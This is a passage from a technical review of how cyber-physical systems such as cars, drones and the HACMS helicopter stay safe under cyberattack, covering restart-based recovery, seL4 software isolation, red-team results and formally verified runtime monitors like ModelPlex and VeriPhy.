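Their framework also covers plants that can tolerate brief violations. It assigns a cost to every moment the plant spends outside its normal limits. The plant is safe with respect to a budget B if the total cost in each attack cycle is at most B, so a budget of zero allows no violation. The cost can measure only how long a violation lasts, or also how large it is.

In one example, a room should stay below 22 degrees and normally stays at or below 21. An attacker can heat it by 0.2 degrees per minute for 10 minutes, after which the controller cools it by 0.1 degrees per minute. Starting from 21 degrees, the room reaches 23 and needs 20 minutes to return, so successful attacks must begin at least 30 minutes apart. In each cycle, the room is above 22 degrees for 5 minutes while heating and 10 while cooling, which is acceptable if the limit on unsafe time is 15 minutes but not if it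 is 10.

Niu and colleagues apply this method to a Boeing 747 whose yaw rate should stay within 0.025 radians per second to keep passengers comfortable and baggage safe. The controller updates 20 times a second. With backup controllers, recovery takes four updates, or 0.2 s. The main controllers run differently arranged software, so an exploit makes them crash within two updates instead of giving the attacker control. A buffer delays the inputs to the backup, and the system empties it before the malicious input gets through. The backup then restores the other controllers within two more updates. Without a backup, the controller has to reboot, and recovery takes six updates.

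In simulations of particular attacks, the cost of the violations was 0.0038 with spares and 0.0104 without, both below the budget of 0.02. But the printed parameters don't support the general guarantee under either of the paper's definitions of cost. With spares, the paper's formula gives a worst case of 0.36 if cost measures only time and 0.072 if it also measures the size of the violation. The parameters also allow the yaw rate to reach about 25 times its normal limit.

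*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) also uses one method to analyse designs with spare controllers and designs with restarts, so engineers can compare them.

### Several controllers under attack

An attacker may capture several connected controllers at once or one after another. Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, avoid checking every possible order. For each controller, they calculate the fastest rate r at which its capture can reduce the safety margin. If controller i takes Tᵢ seconds to recover and the system starts with a margin c, it stays safe when

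r₁T₁ + r₂T₂ + … ≤ c.

The losses add up the same way regardless of the order or overlap of the attacks. But the condition allows each controller to be captured only once per attack cycle and requires the system to regain its full margin before the next cycle begins.

The example has three heated rooms whose average temperature must stay between 15 and 20 degrees. The model runs much faster than real rooms, and recovery takes about 0.009 s for two rooms and 0.1 s for the third. The average stayed within these limits in three simulated attacks, but fell below 15 degrees when recovery took roughly 30% longer.

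The paper's calculation for this example contains an error. It divides the margin of 5 into eight bands, because an attacker can reduce the margin faster in some bands than in others. The theorem covers the worst case by taking the fastest bands first. With the printed rates, the three losses then total about 8.3, which exceeds the margin. The printed total of 4.85 is close to what taking the slowest bands first would give. The rooms would have to recover about twice as fast for the theorem to guarantee safety.

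Recovery actions can also expose the system to further attacks. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) therefore looks for sequences of actions that avoid this while bringing the system to a protected set of states.

### Taking turns

A plant with only one controller has no working controller during a restart. Fu, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection*, use several controllers in rotation. While one runs the plant, the others restart. If there are n controllers and a restart takes R seconds, each turn lasts

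R/(n − 1) seconds.

If a controller takes 1 s to restart, four controllers can rotate in turns of 0.33 s and eleven in turns of 0.1 s, with a freshly restarted controller ready at every switch. Shorter turns give an attacker less time to capture and use a controller. An attack detector can further limit the damage by setting the command to a safe preset value until the next switch. The rotation also removes attackers that the detector misses.

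Each controller has to authenticate itself at the start of its turn, which limits how many controllers are useful. In a simulated power generator with a restart time of 0.35 s, authentication takes 0.05 s. With six controllers, each turn lasts 0.07 s, which leaves only 0.02 s to control the generator, but the generator still settled. With eight, authentication would take up the whole turn.

The proof shows that the average squared size of the system's deviations, over all the random times an attacker might need, stays finite. This is a weaker guarantee than safety, because a car could satisfy it and still crash.

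The share of each turn that must be free of the attacker depends on how fast the plant recovers under control and how fast it gets worse under attack. In Fu and colleagues' main example, it is about 86%. The theorem requires a certain quantity to be below 1, and they report 5.5 with one controller, 1.03 with four and approximately 1 with eleven. The simulated system stayed bounded with eleven controllers, but a value of approximately 1 doesn't clearly meet the theorem's condition.

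### What a restart can't repair

Restarting removes an attacker only if the stored software is clean. Abdi Taghi Abad assumes that changing it requires physical access to the machine, which rules out updates over the network. Some designs save the clean copy during operation instead. The drone in *Reinforcement Learning-based Optimal Control and Software Rejuvenation* (2023) saves it before connecting to the network, when the system is assumed to be clean. If malware is already present at that point, every restart brings it back. Fu and colleagues show that rotation can tolerate a few permanently compromised controllers, but only one of eleven in their main example.

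A clean copy also contains the original vulnerability, so the attacker can repeat the exploit after every restart. The safety proofs for restarts account for this, but the plant may never do anything useful, as in the helicopter test. Rearranging the software at each restart can slow the attacker down, but fixing the vulnerability requires new software.

*Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) replaces the compromised part of a vehicle's software with a neural network trained to imitate it. The network is unlikely to contain the same vulnerability, and the vehicle doesn't have to reboot. Under attack, the test vehicles ended an average of 7.8 m from their destinations, compared with 48.2 m for an earlier method that replaced the compromised part's output with default values. Chameleon needs a working attack detector, assumes that the attacker doesn't fully control the computer, and comes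 with no proof of safety.

A restart also does not stop false sensor readings that originate outside the computer. Suppose the car is 45 m from the obstacle but its distance sensor reads 60 m. The restarted software sets the timer to 0.30 s, although the true safe capture time is 0.18 s. If an attacker then accelerates until the restart is complete, the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s. The safe controller therefore needs trusted or redundant sensors, or a filter such as the one by Tan and colleagues.

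Restarts also erase the controller's memory. A car that calculates its speed from successive distance readings then needs at least two new readings before it can decide anything. Abdi Taghi Abad therefore recommends restarts only for controllers that need no past information. Loading saved data can help, but an attacker may have altered it.

Some plants become unsafe before an ordinary restart can finish. Restoring a snapshot of the running software is faster than rebooting. *FIRED* (2017) tests frequent resets on a drone and a car engine, and restoring the flight controller from a snapshot took about 3 ms. If that is still too slow, the designer has to limit the actuators, keep the plant farther from danger, or protect the safe controller so that it never needs to restart.

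## Keeping a software compromise confined to one part of the controller

If the car's planner and its safety monitor run on the same computer, the monitor protects the car only if an attacker who takes over the planner can't also change the monitor. Many computers don't prevent this. The original mission software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, for example, was a single large application running on Linux. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) reports that in 2013, professional attackers got far enough into the helicopter's systems to be able to crash it or send it anywhere they chose.

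A proof that assumes an attacker has taken over only part of the controller needs evidence that one compromised program can't take over the others. A suitable operating system kernel can provide much of that evidence.

### How a kernel separates programs

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the processor and memory. In Linux, it includes device drivers, file systems and network software, and an error in any of these can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A microkernel contains only what programs need to run side by side, such as memory management, scheduling and message passing. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs.

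Memory isolation prevents programs from accessing each other's data. Whenever a program uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in a table for that program, and only the kernel can change the table. If the planner's table has no entry for the monitor's memory, no instruction in the planner can read or change that memory.

Programs still have to communicate, and capabilities control how. A capability is a permission that names one object and what its holder may do with it, such as "send messages to the monitor". The kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory, so a program can use the ones it holds but can't forge new ones. The designer of the car could hand them out like this:

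| Program | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Planner | send proposals to the monitor |
| Monitor | receive proposals and sensor readings, send commands to the driver |
| Brake and motor driver | receive commands from the monitor, operate the brakes and motor |

An attacker who captures the planner can propose anything but can't contact the driver, which is what the no-bypass rule requires.

### What the proofs about seL4 cover and assume

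seL4 is a microkernel with about 10,000 lines of C. Its developers have proved several properties of it with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL:

- Functional correctness: the C code behaves only as its specification allows. This rules out buffer overflows and many other common errors.
- Binary correctness: the machine code does what the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
- Authority confinement: no program ever gains more authority than the system's access policy allows.
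- Integrity: no program can change data that the policy doesn't allow it to change.
- Confidentiality: no program can learn about another without permission.
- Availability: no program can interfere with another's access to resources.

If the planner's only capability is to send messages to the monitor, integrity means that the planner can change only its own memory, the monitor's message buffer, and whether the monitor is waiting or running. This holds even if the attacker has replaced all of the planner's code.

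seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs. The hardware must work as the model predicts. About 340 lines of Arm assembly and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, as must the management of the processor's caches. No device may overwrite the kernel's memory directly. The confidentiality proof also does not cover timing channels, in which a program infers a secret from how long an operation takes.

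The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the team completed its proof in 2009. In the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. An engineer who relies on seL4 should therefore examine the proof's assumptions first. The version also matters, because some properties have proofs only for certain processors and settings.

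### The two aircraft of the HACMS programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tried this approach on two aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The avionics company Rockwell Collins led the project from 2012 to 2017, with Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the seL4 team. They developed their tools on a modified commercial quadcopter and then applied them to the Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

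A "Red Team" of professional attackers first tested the original software. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team hijacked the quadcopter's unencrypted radio link, among other things. The team also compromised the helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors in third-party components.

Each aircraft has two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and flies the aircraft. The mission computer communicates with the ground, runs the camera and sends commands to the flight computer. The team divided the mission computer into partitions that seL4 isolates from one another.

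On the quadcopter, one partition is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs ordinary Linux. It contains the camera software, its drivers and the Wi-Fi link, and the designers assumed that attackers might take over all of it. A cryptographic component outside the virtual machine checks every command from the ground. Only this component can reach the driver that sends messages to the flight computer, so compromised camera software can't send flight commands itself.

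The helicopter's mission software was 87,000 lines long, so Boeing's engineers converted it in stages. They first ran the old system unchanged in a virtual machine, which added no security by itself, then split it into partitions and rewrote the most critical ones. They kept the old code for the camera and the data recorder in separate Linux partitions. They also added a component that authenticates the ground station, another that checks which commands the station may give, and a geo-fence that keeps the aircraft inside a rectangle on the map.

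The finished helicopter contained parts with very different levels of assurance:

| Part | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| seL4 on the mission computer | proofs, but not all of them for this processor |
| Rules about which ground station may command what | proofs about a model of the components |
| Rewritten mission software | a programming language, Ivory, that excludes memory errors |
| Flight computer's operating system and innermost control loop | conventional software |
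| Camera software and data recorder | none, because the design only has to contain them |

The team left the innermost control loop unchanged because an attacker could reach it only through the outer loop or the device interfaces, which the team rewrote in Ivory. Ivory prevents errors such as writing past the end of an array, but a program without memory errors can still compute the wrong answer. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) reports that the proof of Ivory's compiler was still in progress. The quadcopter's code also contained about 2,500 automatic checks for errors such as division by zero, and the team had not yet proved that these checks would never fail.

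The kernel's proofs also covered the aircraft less fully than the programme's reputation suggests. According to Klein and colleagues, the complete set was current only for ARMv7 processors in 2018. The quadcopter's mission computer had an ARMv7 processor, but with the processor features that virtual machines need, only the proof of functional correctness was current. The helicopter's mission computer had an Intel processor. The seL4 project still lists the kernel's configuration with Intel's 64-bit virtualisation features as unverified, and developers have found defects in it.

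### Attacks with inside access

The Red Team received all the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries. After the first phase, the team could start from non-critical software aboard the aircraft instead of having to break in from outside. On the helicopter, they had root access to the camera's virtual machine, which gave them full control of it.

DARPA's *HACMS* states that the Red Team had six weeks to attack the modified helicopter and never got out of the camera partition. On the quadcopter, the researchers let an attacker use the virtual machine to start a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until it uses up the computer's resources, and the flight continued normally. Cofer and colleagues report that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. This is good evidence because the attackers knew the design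 and started from inside the system, but it is still evidence from testing. The Red Team's final report called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack".

The helicopter's kernel configuration was unverified, so DARPA's description of the hackers as "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition" is too strong for it.

### The flight of February 2017

The final demonstration took place on 9 February 2017 near Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona. Rockwell Collins describes two attacks.

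In one attack, a compromised maintenance device occupied the USB socket that normally holds the data recorder's drive. The Red Team had built the device from a Raspberry Pi Zero, a very small computer. It emulated a keyboard and typed in a virus that repeatedly ordered the camera to fold away. On the original software, the virus spread from the data recorder and disabled the camera, but on the new software it stayed in the data recorder's partition.

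Boeing simulated the other attack by changing the camera software. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles whatever point the camera is pointed at. The altered software reported a point on a mountain just outside the geo-fence, so that the helicopter would leave its permitted area. The geo-fence component, which continuously checks position and velocity, commanded the helicopter to circle inside the boundary instead.

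Isolation alone could not have stopped this second attack, because the camera was allowed to influence the flight in this mode and sent its false coordinates through a permitted channel. The geo-fence acted as a trusted monitor, as in runtime assurance, and isolation kept the camera software from tampering with it.

The published accounts of the flight disagree:

| Account | People aboard | Attack in flight |
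|---|---|---|
| Rockwell Collins | a safety pilot | a prepared virus and a simulated camera attack |
| Klein and colleagues | a safety pilot, who didn't touch the controls | rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick |
| DARPA | two test pilots | the Red Team tries to leave its partition |

Rockwell Collins' account is the most reliable on the setup, since the company wrote it for the Air Force in the same year and describes the devices, code changes and approvals in detail. It doesn't rule out a second person aboard. It suggests that the attacks in the air followed a script and that the open-ended attempts took place on the ground. The safety pilot could override the computers, and the team kept one new component, which detects whether the helicopter has landed, out of the flight because showing a compromised version near the ground seemed too risky. In simulation, a false "landed"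 signal in the air made the helicopter unstable.

DARPA also reports that participants in a 2021 "hack the drone" challenge at the DEF CON hacking conference failed to hack it. DARPA doesn't say how many people took part, how long they had or what access they started with, so this adds little to the Red Team's results. DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks.

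### From isolated software to a safe machine

The proofs for the two aircraft concern software and messages, for example whether a command without valid authentication can reach the flight computer. They don't establish that the aircraft can't crash. Cofer and colleagues assume that an authorised user may send any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. They also exclude radio jamming, because nobody can prevent it, and require only that the aircraft follow a set procedure when it loses contact.

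A physical safety proof has the opposite gap. The car's proof with a trusted monitor covers any proposal u from the planner, but it assumes that the attacker changes nothing else. Isolation can supply this premise in three steps:

1. The access policy allows the planner to write only to its own memory and the monitor's message buffer.
2. By the integrity theorem, the planner changes nothing else, whatever code the attacker runs in it.
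3. Each pass of the real software therefore matches a pass of the hybrid program in which u becomes any number and the trusted lines run as written. The safety proof covers every such pass.

The partitions determine which attacks the proof has to cover. If the designer puts the distance sensor's driver in the same partition as the planner, an attacker who takes over the planner can also falsify the distance, so the model needs dₛ := * as well as u := *. With only one distance sensor, the monitor can then no longer guarantee safety.

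The third step also needs the monitor to run on time, which integrity doesn't guarantee. The designer has to reserve enough processor time for the monitor to read the sensors, check the proposal and send a command every 0.1 s. Researchers have calculated upper limits on how long seL4's own operations take, but the monitor and the drivers need such limits too. The monitor's code must also match the verified model, which is a separate problem. It must also withstand malformed messages, because an attacker can put anything in the message buffer. DARPA notes that errors in the code that interprets incoming data account for a significant share of successful attacks.

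Isolation also doesn't stop an attacker from taking over several programs separately if they share a flaw, as the controllers of pumps P1 and P2 in the three-tank water plant might.

### Isolation built into the processor

Many processors can separate trusted from untrusted software without a verified kernel. TrustZone, a feature of Arm chips, divides memory and devices between a secure state and a non-secure one. Code in the non-secure state can enter the secure state only through designated functions. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) uses this separation to protect a check on an anti-lock brake controller while the controller runs in the non-secure state.

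The controller tries to keep the wheel's slip ratio at 0.12, where the tyre brakes best. The secure software reads the sensors before the controller does, and after each control cycle it checks whether the slip lies within

0.12 ± e^(−kt),

where t is the time since braking began and k depends on the design of the control loop. If the slip leaves this range, or the controller misses its deadline, a backup controller takes over.

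In a simulation, a car braked from 35 m/s to 5 m/s while an attacker changed the slip that the controller aimed for:

| Slip the attacker sets | Distance without the check | Distance with the check | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 62.87 m | 62.87 m | – |
| 0.1 | 63.63 m | 63.56 m | 0.88 s |
| 0.5 | 71.87 m | 64.20 m | 0.29 s |
| 0.9 | 90.68 m | 63.87 m | 0.18 s |

The check greatly reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it, because it reacts only after the wheel has started to behave abnormally. At the start of braking, the upper limit on slip is 1.12, so the check can't detect even a fully locked wheel, which has a slip of 1. By contrast, a monitor that applies the condition ψ rejects a dangerous command before it reaches the brakes.

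Longari and colleagues measured the check's computing time on a real board. It takes 0.027 ms per cycle with stored tables and 0.502 ms with a standard mathematics library. They call both negligible, although the slower version uses 10% of the 5 ms available.

CyFence relies on several trusted parts:

- the TrustZone hardware and the code that assigns memory and devices to the secure state
- all the software in the secure state
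- the sensors and the car's internal network
- the estimate of the car's speed, which the slip calculation needs
- the model behind the limits, which leaves out uncertainty about the real brakes and road
- the backup controller, which the attacker must be unable to reach.

TrustZone gives the designer two compartments, while seL4 can separate many. An error in the software in TrustZone's secure compartment could let an attacker through the barrier between the two, and no proof comparable to seL4's covers that software. For this reason, Longari and colleagues keep the secure part small and leave the complex, frequently updated controller outside it.

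### Ways around the isolation

Some devices use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without going through the processor, and the tables that separate programs don't restrict this access. An attacker who takes over a disk driver might instruct the disk controller to overwrite the monitor or even the kernel. An IOMMU, which applies a second set of tables to devices, can prevent this if the computer has one and the software sets it up correctly. Otherwise, the driver itself must be formally verified.

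A shared bus creates a similar gap outside the computer. seL4 controls which programs on the quadcopter's mission computer can use the bus to the flight computer, but it doesn't control other devices on that bus. If one of them can imitate the mission computer, the attacker doesn't need to break seL4's isolation. The helicopter instead used a dedicated connection between its two computers. CyFence assumes that the car's network is secure.

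Timing channels mainly threaten secrets. If compromised camera software could infer the cryptographic key from the timing of the cryptographic component, an accomplice on the ground could send authenticated commands. The aircraft would still obey only authenticated commands, but this would no longer protect it. A safety proof that holds for every possible proposal doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't rely on a secret.

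Hardware can also fail in ways that the proofs assume it won't. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory locations so often that bits change in neighbouring ones, which may belong to another program. Rockwell Collins says that seL4 does not protect against this attack.

A configuration error can break the isolation between components even if the kernel has no flaws. A system like the quadcopter's contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a single mistaken permission could let the planner write to the monitor's memory. The integrity theorem would still hold, because the policy would allow that write. The HACMS team therefore generated the configuration from a diagram of the components, along with a proof that the two match. As of 2018, the proofs about the generated communication code covered only one type of connection, and the link to the system's overall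 security argument was still informal.

Device drivers caused the HACMS team more trouble than anything else during integration. One failed to clear an interrupt, which delayed other tasks until the quadcopter's software failed. Another driver's clock ran 33% slow. On the car, such a clock would stretch the 0.1 s between decisions to about 0.15 s. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 42.9 m from the obstacle, would correctly pass the test for accelerating but then hit the obstacle at about 3.6 m/s, even with no attacker and every partition intact.

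### What a software proof costs now

The original seL4 proof took 20 person-years. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, according to *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*. At that rate, few companies could put in the work to verify anything larger than a kernel.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof.

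The proofs for the 123 libraries establish much less than those for seL4. They show that 239 test programs that call the libraries don't crash or commit memory errors, given inputs under 64 MB and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A library that decodes camera images could meet this standard and still decode them wrongly.

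Proofs about libraries would still complement proofs about the kernel. Memory errors in third-party code helped the Red Team break into the original helicopter. Library proofs make it harder for an attacker to capture a partition, and the kernel proofs stop an attacker who does capture one from leaving it.

Two MIT researchers, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), provide a closer comparison with seL4. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, they used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days, or a little over half a person-year if both worked on it throughout. The proof has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for every line of the kernel, and the work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The researchers still had to plan the proof in detail and design its main concepts, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as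 their paper.

The xv6 proof covers several things that the seL4 proofs assume, including the start-up code, the assembly code and DMA by the disk controller. It also covers several processor cores running at once, and it shows that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory. The proof still assumes that its model of the hardware is accurate.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work lies in deciding what to prove and about which model. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but xv6 supports their point. Its theorem doesn't cover leaks between programs or guarantee that a program will ever get its turn on the processor. A car's monitor running on this kernel could therefore wait forever, letting the car hit the obstacle, without violating anything in the proof.

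## Connecting the verified model to the running code

Isolation keeps an attacker away from the monitor's code, but someone still has to show that the code matches the verified model. The car's model is a hybrid program, which no computer can run directly because it leaves the choice between accelerating and braking open, uses exact real numbers, and assumes that decisions take no time. Engineers have to pick one of the permitted behaviours, write it as code, compile the code, schedule it on a processor, and run it with real sensors and motors. A mistake at any of these steps can cause a crash even if the proof is correct.

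### Choosing a behaviour and writing the code

The car's proof holds for any rule that chooses between the permitted commands. Another reason to prefer such permissive models, according to Platzer, is that designers can always restrict them later by adding tests, but can't properly loosen a model that has only one behaviour.

Claims in angle brackets don't carry over to the code in the same way. A proof may show that at least one of the model's runs takes the car to its destination, but a controller that always brakes uses only runs the model permits and never gets there.

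Translating the model's tests into code also requires care. When ψ is false, the model discards the run that would have accelerated. A real controller can't discard a run, so the code needs an "else" branch with a command that the model permits. Programmers can also write the wrong test, as may have happened in the published code for the hardened water plant.

The proof also holds when an attacker chooses the commands, but only if the code rejects every command that the model forbids. The proof of the model doesn't show that the code does this.

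### Real numbers and machine numbers

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. At a speed of 20 m/s and a distance of 42.814 m, both sides of ψ are about 428. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers of that size are about 0.00003 apart, so rounding shifts the distance at which the car may accelerate by a few micrometres. This shift is harmless on the road, but ψ has no margin for rounding error, so strictly speaking the proof no longer applies.

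Rounding is more dangerous when it accumulates. Suppose a water plant's controller keeps time in the same format and adds 0.1 s at every step. When the count reaches 2²¹ seconds, or about 24 days, neighbouring numbers in that format are 0.25 apart. Adding 0.1 then rounds back to the old value, and the clock stops. From then on, any check for late decisions that uses this clock will pass.

Integer arithmetic can overflow, even though it avoids rounding. Suppose the car's code uses 32-bit integers and measures everything in millimetres and seconds. At 50 m/s, v² is 2.5 billion, which exceeds the format's maximum of about 2.1 billion. On most processors the result wraps round, and the right-hand side of ψ becomes about −1.7 billion. The test then passes with the obstacle 100 m away, although the car needs 257 m.

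A car that never exceeds 40 m/s would not trigger this error by itself, but an attacker could. In the earlier design that uses the highest of three speed readings, a false high reading can only make the car brake. With this overflow, a false reading of 50 m/s makes the car accelerate towards an obstacle 42 m away.

Compilers can introduce errors, and an attacker who controls the computer that builds the software can insert them deliberately. Checking the source code doesn't reveal either kind.

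### Missed deadlines

The car's proof assumes that at most ε seconds pass between decisions. Doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 s raises the distance required for accelerating at 20 m/s:

| | ε = 0.1 s | ε = 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while accelerating | 2.01 m | 4.04 m |
| Speed reached | 20.2 m/s | 20.4 m/s |
| Distance to brake from that speed | 40.80 m | 41.62 m |
| Total | 42.81 m | 45.66 m |

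Suppose the code tests for 42.81 m, but the controller skips one decision because another program is using the processor. A car that began accelerating 43 m from the obstacle is then 38.96 m away, moving at 20.4 m/s, and hits it at about 5.2 m/s. If the designer sets ε to 0.2 s and still schedules a decision every 0.1 s, the proof covers a single missed decision. It doesn't cover an attacker who can keep the processor busy for longer, so the scheduler also has to reserve time for the controller.

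The delay between reading the sensors and moving the actuators also matters. If a command takes 0.03 s to reach the brakes, the car may keep accelerating for 0.13 s after a reading. In that case it needs 43.66 m to stop, even if every decision is on schedule.

### ModelPlex: testing whether the car still fits the model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives a test from the model instead of trying to prove that the code matches it. The test runs alongside the controller and checks whether the observed behaviour fits the model.

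The method starts with a formula in differential dynamic logic stating that the model has at least one run that leads from the previous values to the new ones. KeYmaera X then removes the program from this formula step by step. A choice becomes "or", a test becomes a condition, and a differential equation becomes its solution or a bound on it. This slow logical work happens in advance and leaves only arithmetic, which a computer can evaluate quickly while the car is driving.

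For the car, let a plus sign mark the new values. The part of the test that concerns the controller's command is

(ψ ∧ a⁺ = A) ∨ a⁺ = −B,

and the part that concerns the motion is

d⁺ = d − vt⁺ − at⁺²/2,  v⁺ = v + at⁺,  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε,

with both speeds at least zero. Mitsch and Platzer warn that people easily make mistakes when they write such tests by hand. The program sets t to 0, for example, so an engineer might require t⁺ = 0, although the clock has advanced by the time of the next reading.

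ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

- The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the actuators and replaces a forbidden one with the fallback.
- The model monitor compares successive readings to check whether the plant moved as the model predicts.
- The prediction monitor checks whether the next state could be dangerous if the plant deviates from the model by up to a stated amount.

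For example, if the car's motor might exceed its command by 0.5 m/s², a prediction monitor would require 43.02 m instead of 42.81 m to let the car accelerate from 20 m/s.

Monitoring the safety condition itself would be simpler but too late. Mitsch and Platzer point out that the harm has happened by the time the condition fails. Monitoring the invariant is also too late, because the car can no longer stop in time when 2Bd > v² first fails.

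The model monitor can also detect a problem too late. On the wet road described earlier, it can't detect that the brakes are weak until the car brakes, and by then a car that accelerated from 43 m can no longer stop in time. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety only if the plant's deviation from the model has a known bound and the monitor runs at least every ε seconds.

Like the monitors described earlier, the controller monitor works against attackers as well as faults. The model monitor can detect a captured motor, since the car speeds up when it should slow down. But detection helps only if something can still stop the car, such as a separate brake or a restart within the safe capture time. A false reading can pass the model monitor if the attacker always adds 18 m to the true distance, because the reading then changes exactly as the model predicts.

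### VeriPhy: carrying the proof down to machine code

ModelPlex's tests still use real numbers, and someone has to turn them into a program. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, automate this step and prove that the result is correct. Their tool works as follows:

1. KeYmaera X checks the safety proof of the model.
2. ModelPlex derives the monitors, and VeriPhy combines them with the fallback in a program called a sandbox. The sandbox asks the untrusted controller for a command, checks it, sends a safe command to the actuators, reads the sensors, checks the motion and repeats.
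3. VeriPhy replaces each real number with two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound. A proof in Isabelle/HOL shows that any test that passes with these bounds also passes with the real numbers between them.
4. The CakeML compiler turns the sandbox into machine code. Its developers have proved, in the proof assistant HOL4, that the machine code does what the source code does.

With bounds instead of exact values, a test can come out as true, false or unknown. If the bounds on d and v don't determine whether ψ holds, the sandbox uses the fallback. A number too large for 32 bits becomes "infinity" instead of wrapping round. In the overflow example, the calculated distance needed to accelerate would be infinite, so the car would brake.

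The proof doesn't show that the sandbox meets its deadlines. The motion test includes t⁺ ≤ ε, so the sandbox detects a late decision only afterwards. It then stops its loop and passes control to unverified recovery code. The sandbox also stops if it runs out of memory, and the guarantee doesn't hold after either kind of stop.

The trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, includes the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 (about 12,000 lines), a handwritten parser, the programs that solve the arithmetic, and definitions that the team translated by hand from one prover to the other. At runtime, it includes the hardware and the drivers for the sensors and motors. How well the guarantee withstands an attacker depends on what the attacker can change:

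| The attacker changes | Does the guarantee hold? |
|---|---|
| the untrusted controller's commands | Yes. The sandbox replaces any command the model forbids. |
| the sandbox's code or memory | No. The proof assumes memory isolation, which a kernel such as seL4 can provide. |
| the sensor readings | No. The proof takes them as exact. |
| the clock | No. The sandbox can't tell that a decision is late. |
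| the fallback, or the motor that carries it out | No. The sandbox has nothing else to switch to. |

The published example shows how weak the protection against false readings is. It models a slow robot that can stop instantly, and its motion test is d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺). This sets a minimum for the new distance but no maximum, so if the obstacle is 10 cm away and the sensor suddenly reports 200 cm, the test passes and the robot may keep driving. Bohrer and colleagues chose this looser test because real sensors never match the exact equation. It also lets the robot follow an obstacle that moves away.

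According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work rebuilt the method on constructive hybrid games to make it more robust and support more kinds of models.

### Tests on ground robots

Bohrer and colleagues ran their sandbox on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s. It started 75 cm from an obstacle and made a decision every 180 to 220 ms. The distance sensor's driver took up most of that time. One of the two controllers they tested was designed to speed up near the obstacle. The sandbox switched to the fallback about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it.

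The distance sensor can be wrong by 3 cm and detects an obstacle only about 94% of the time. The team therefore added a safety margin of about 3 cm, but the proof doesn't show that this is enough. They also simulated large sensor disturbances and obstacles that moved towards the robot, and the monitor detected both. According to the paper's text, the fallback kept the simulated robot safe in these cases, but the caption of its plot refers to collisions. The proof doesn't cover these cases, because the surroundings no longer behaved as the model assumes.

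In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) apply VeriPhy to a vehicle that steers, accelerates and brakes to follow a chain of waypoints. They prove that the vehicle is safe, meaning that it stays within a set distance of the planned path and has a permitted speed whenever it reaches a waypoint. They also prove that it can always reach its next waypoint, as long as it is moving and hasn't passed that waypoint. The two proofs took 279 and 589 manual steps in KeYmaera X, but engineers can reuse them for other vehicles by changing the parameters.

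They tested the monitors in AirSim, a driving simulator, with a tolerance of 1 m. These are the results for their slowest and fastest proportional-derivative (PD) controllers, which steer according to how far the car is off course, and for amateur human drivers:

| Course | Driver | Average speed | Commands that failed the test | Motion that failed the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | slowest PD | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% |
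| Rectangle | fastest PD | 12.6 m/s | 0.19% | 14% |
| Rectangle | human | 9.9 m/s | 1.14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | slowest PD | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Tight turns | fastest PD | 4.7 m/s | 4.7% | 11% |
| Tight turns | human | 9.7 m/s | 3.61% | 21.1% |
| Wide, fast curves | slowest PD | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide, fast curves | fastest PD | 29.5 m/s | 0.19% | 66% |
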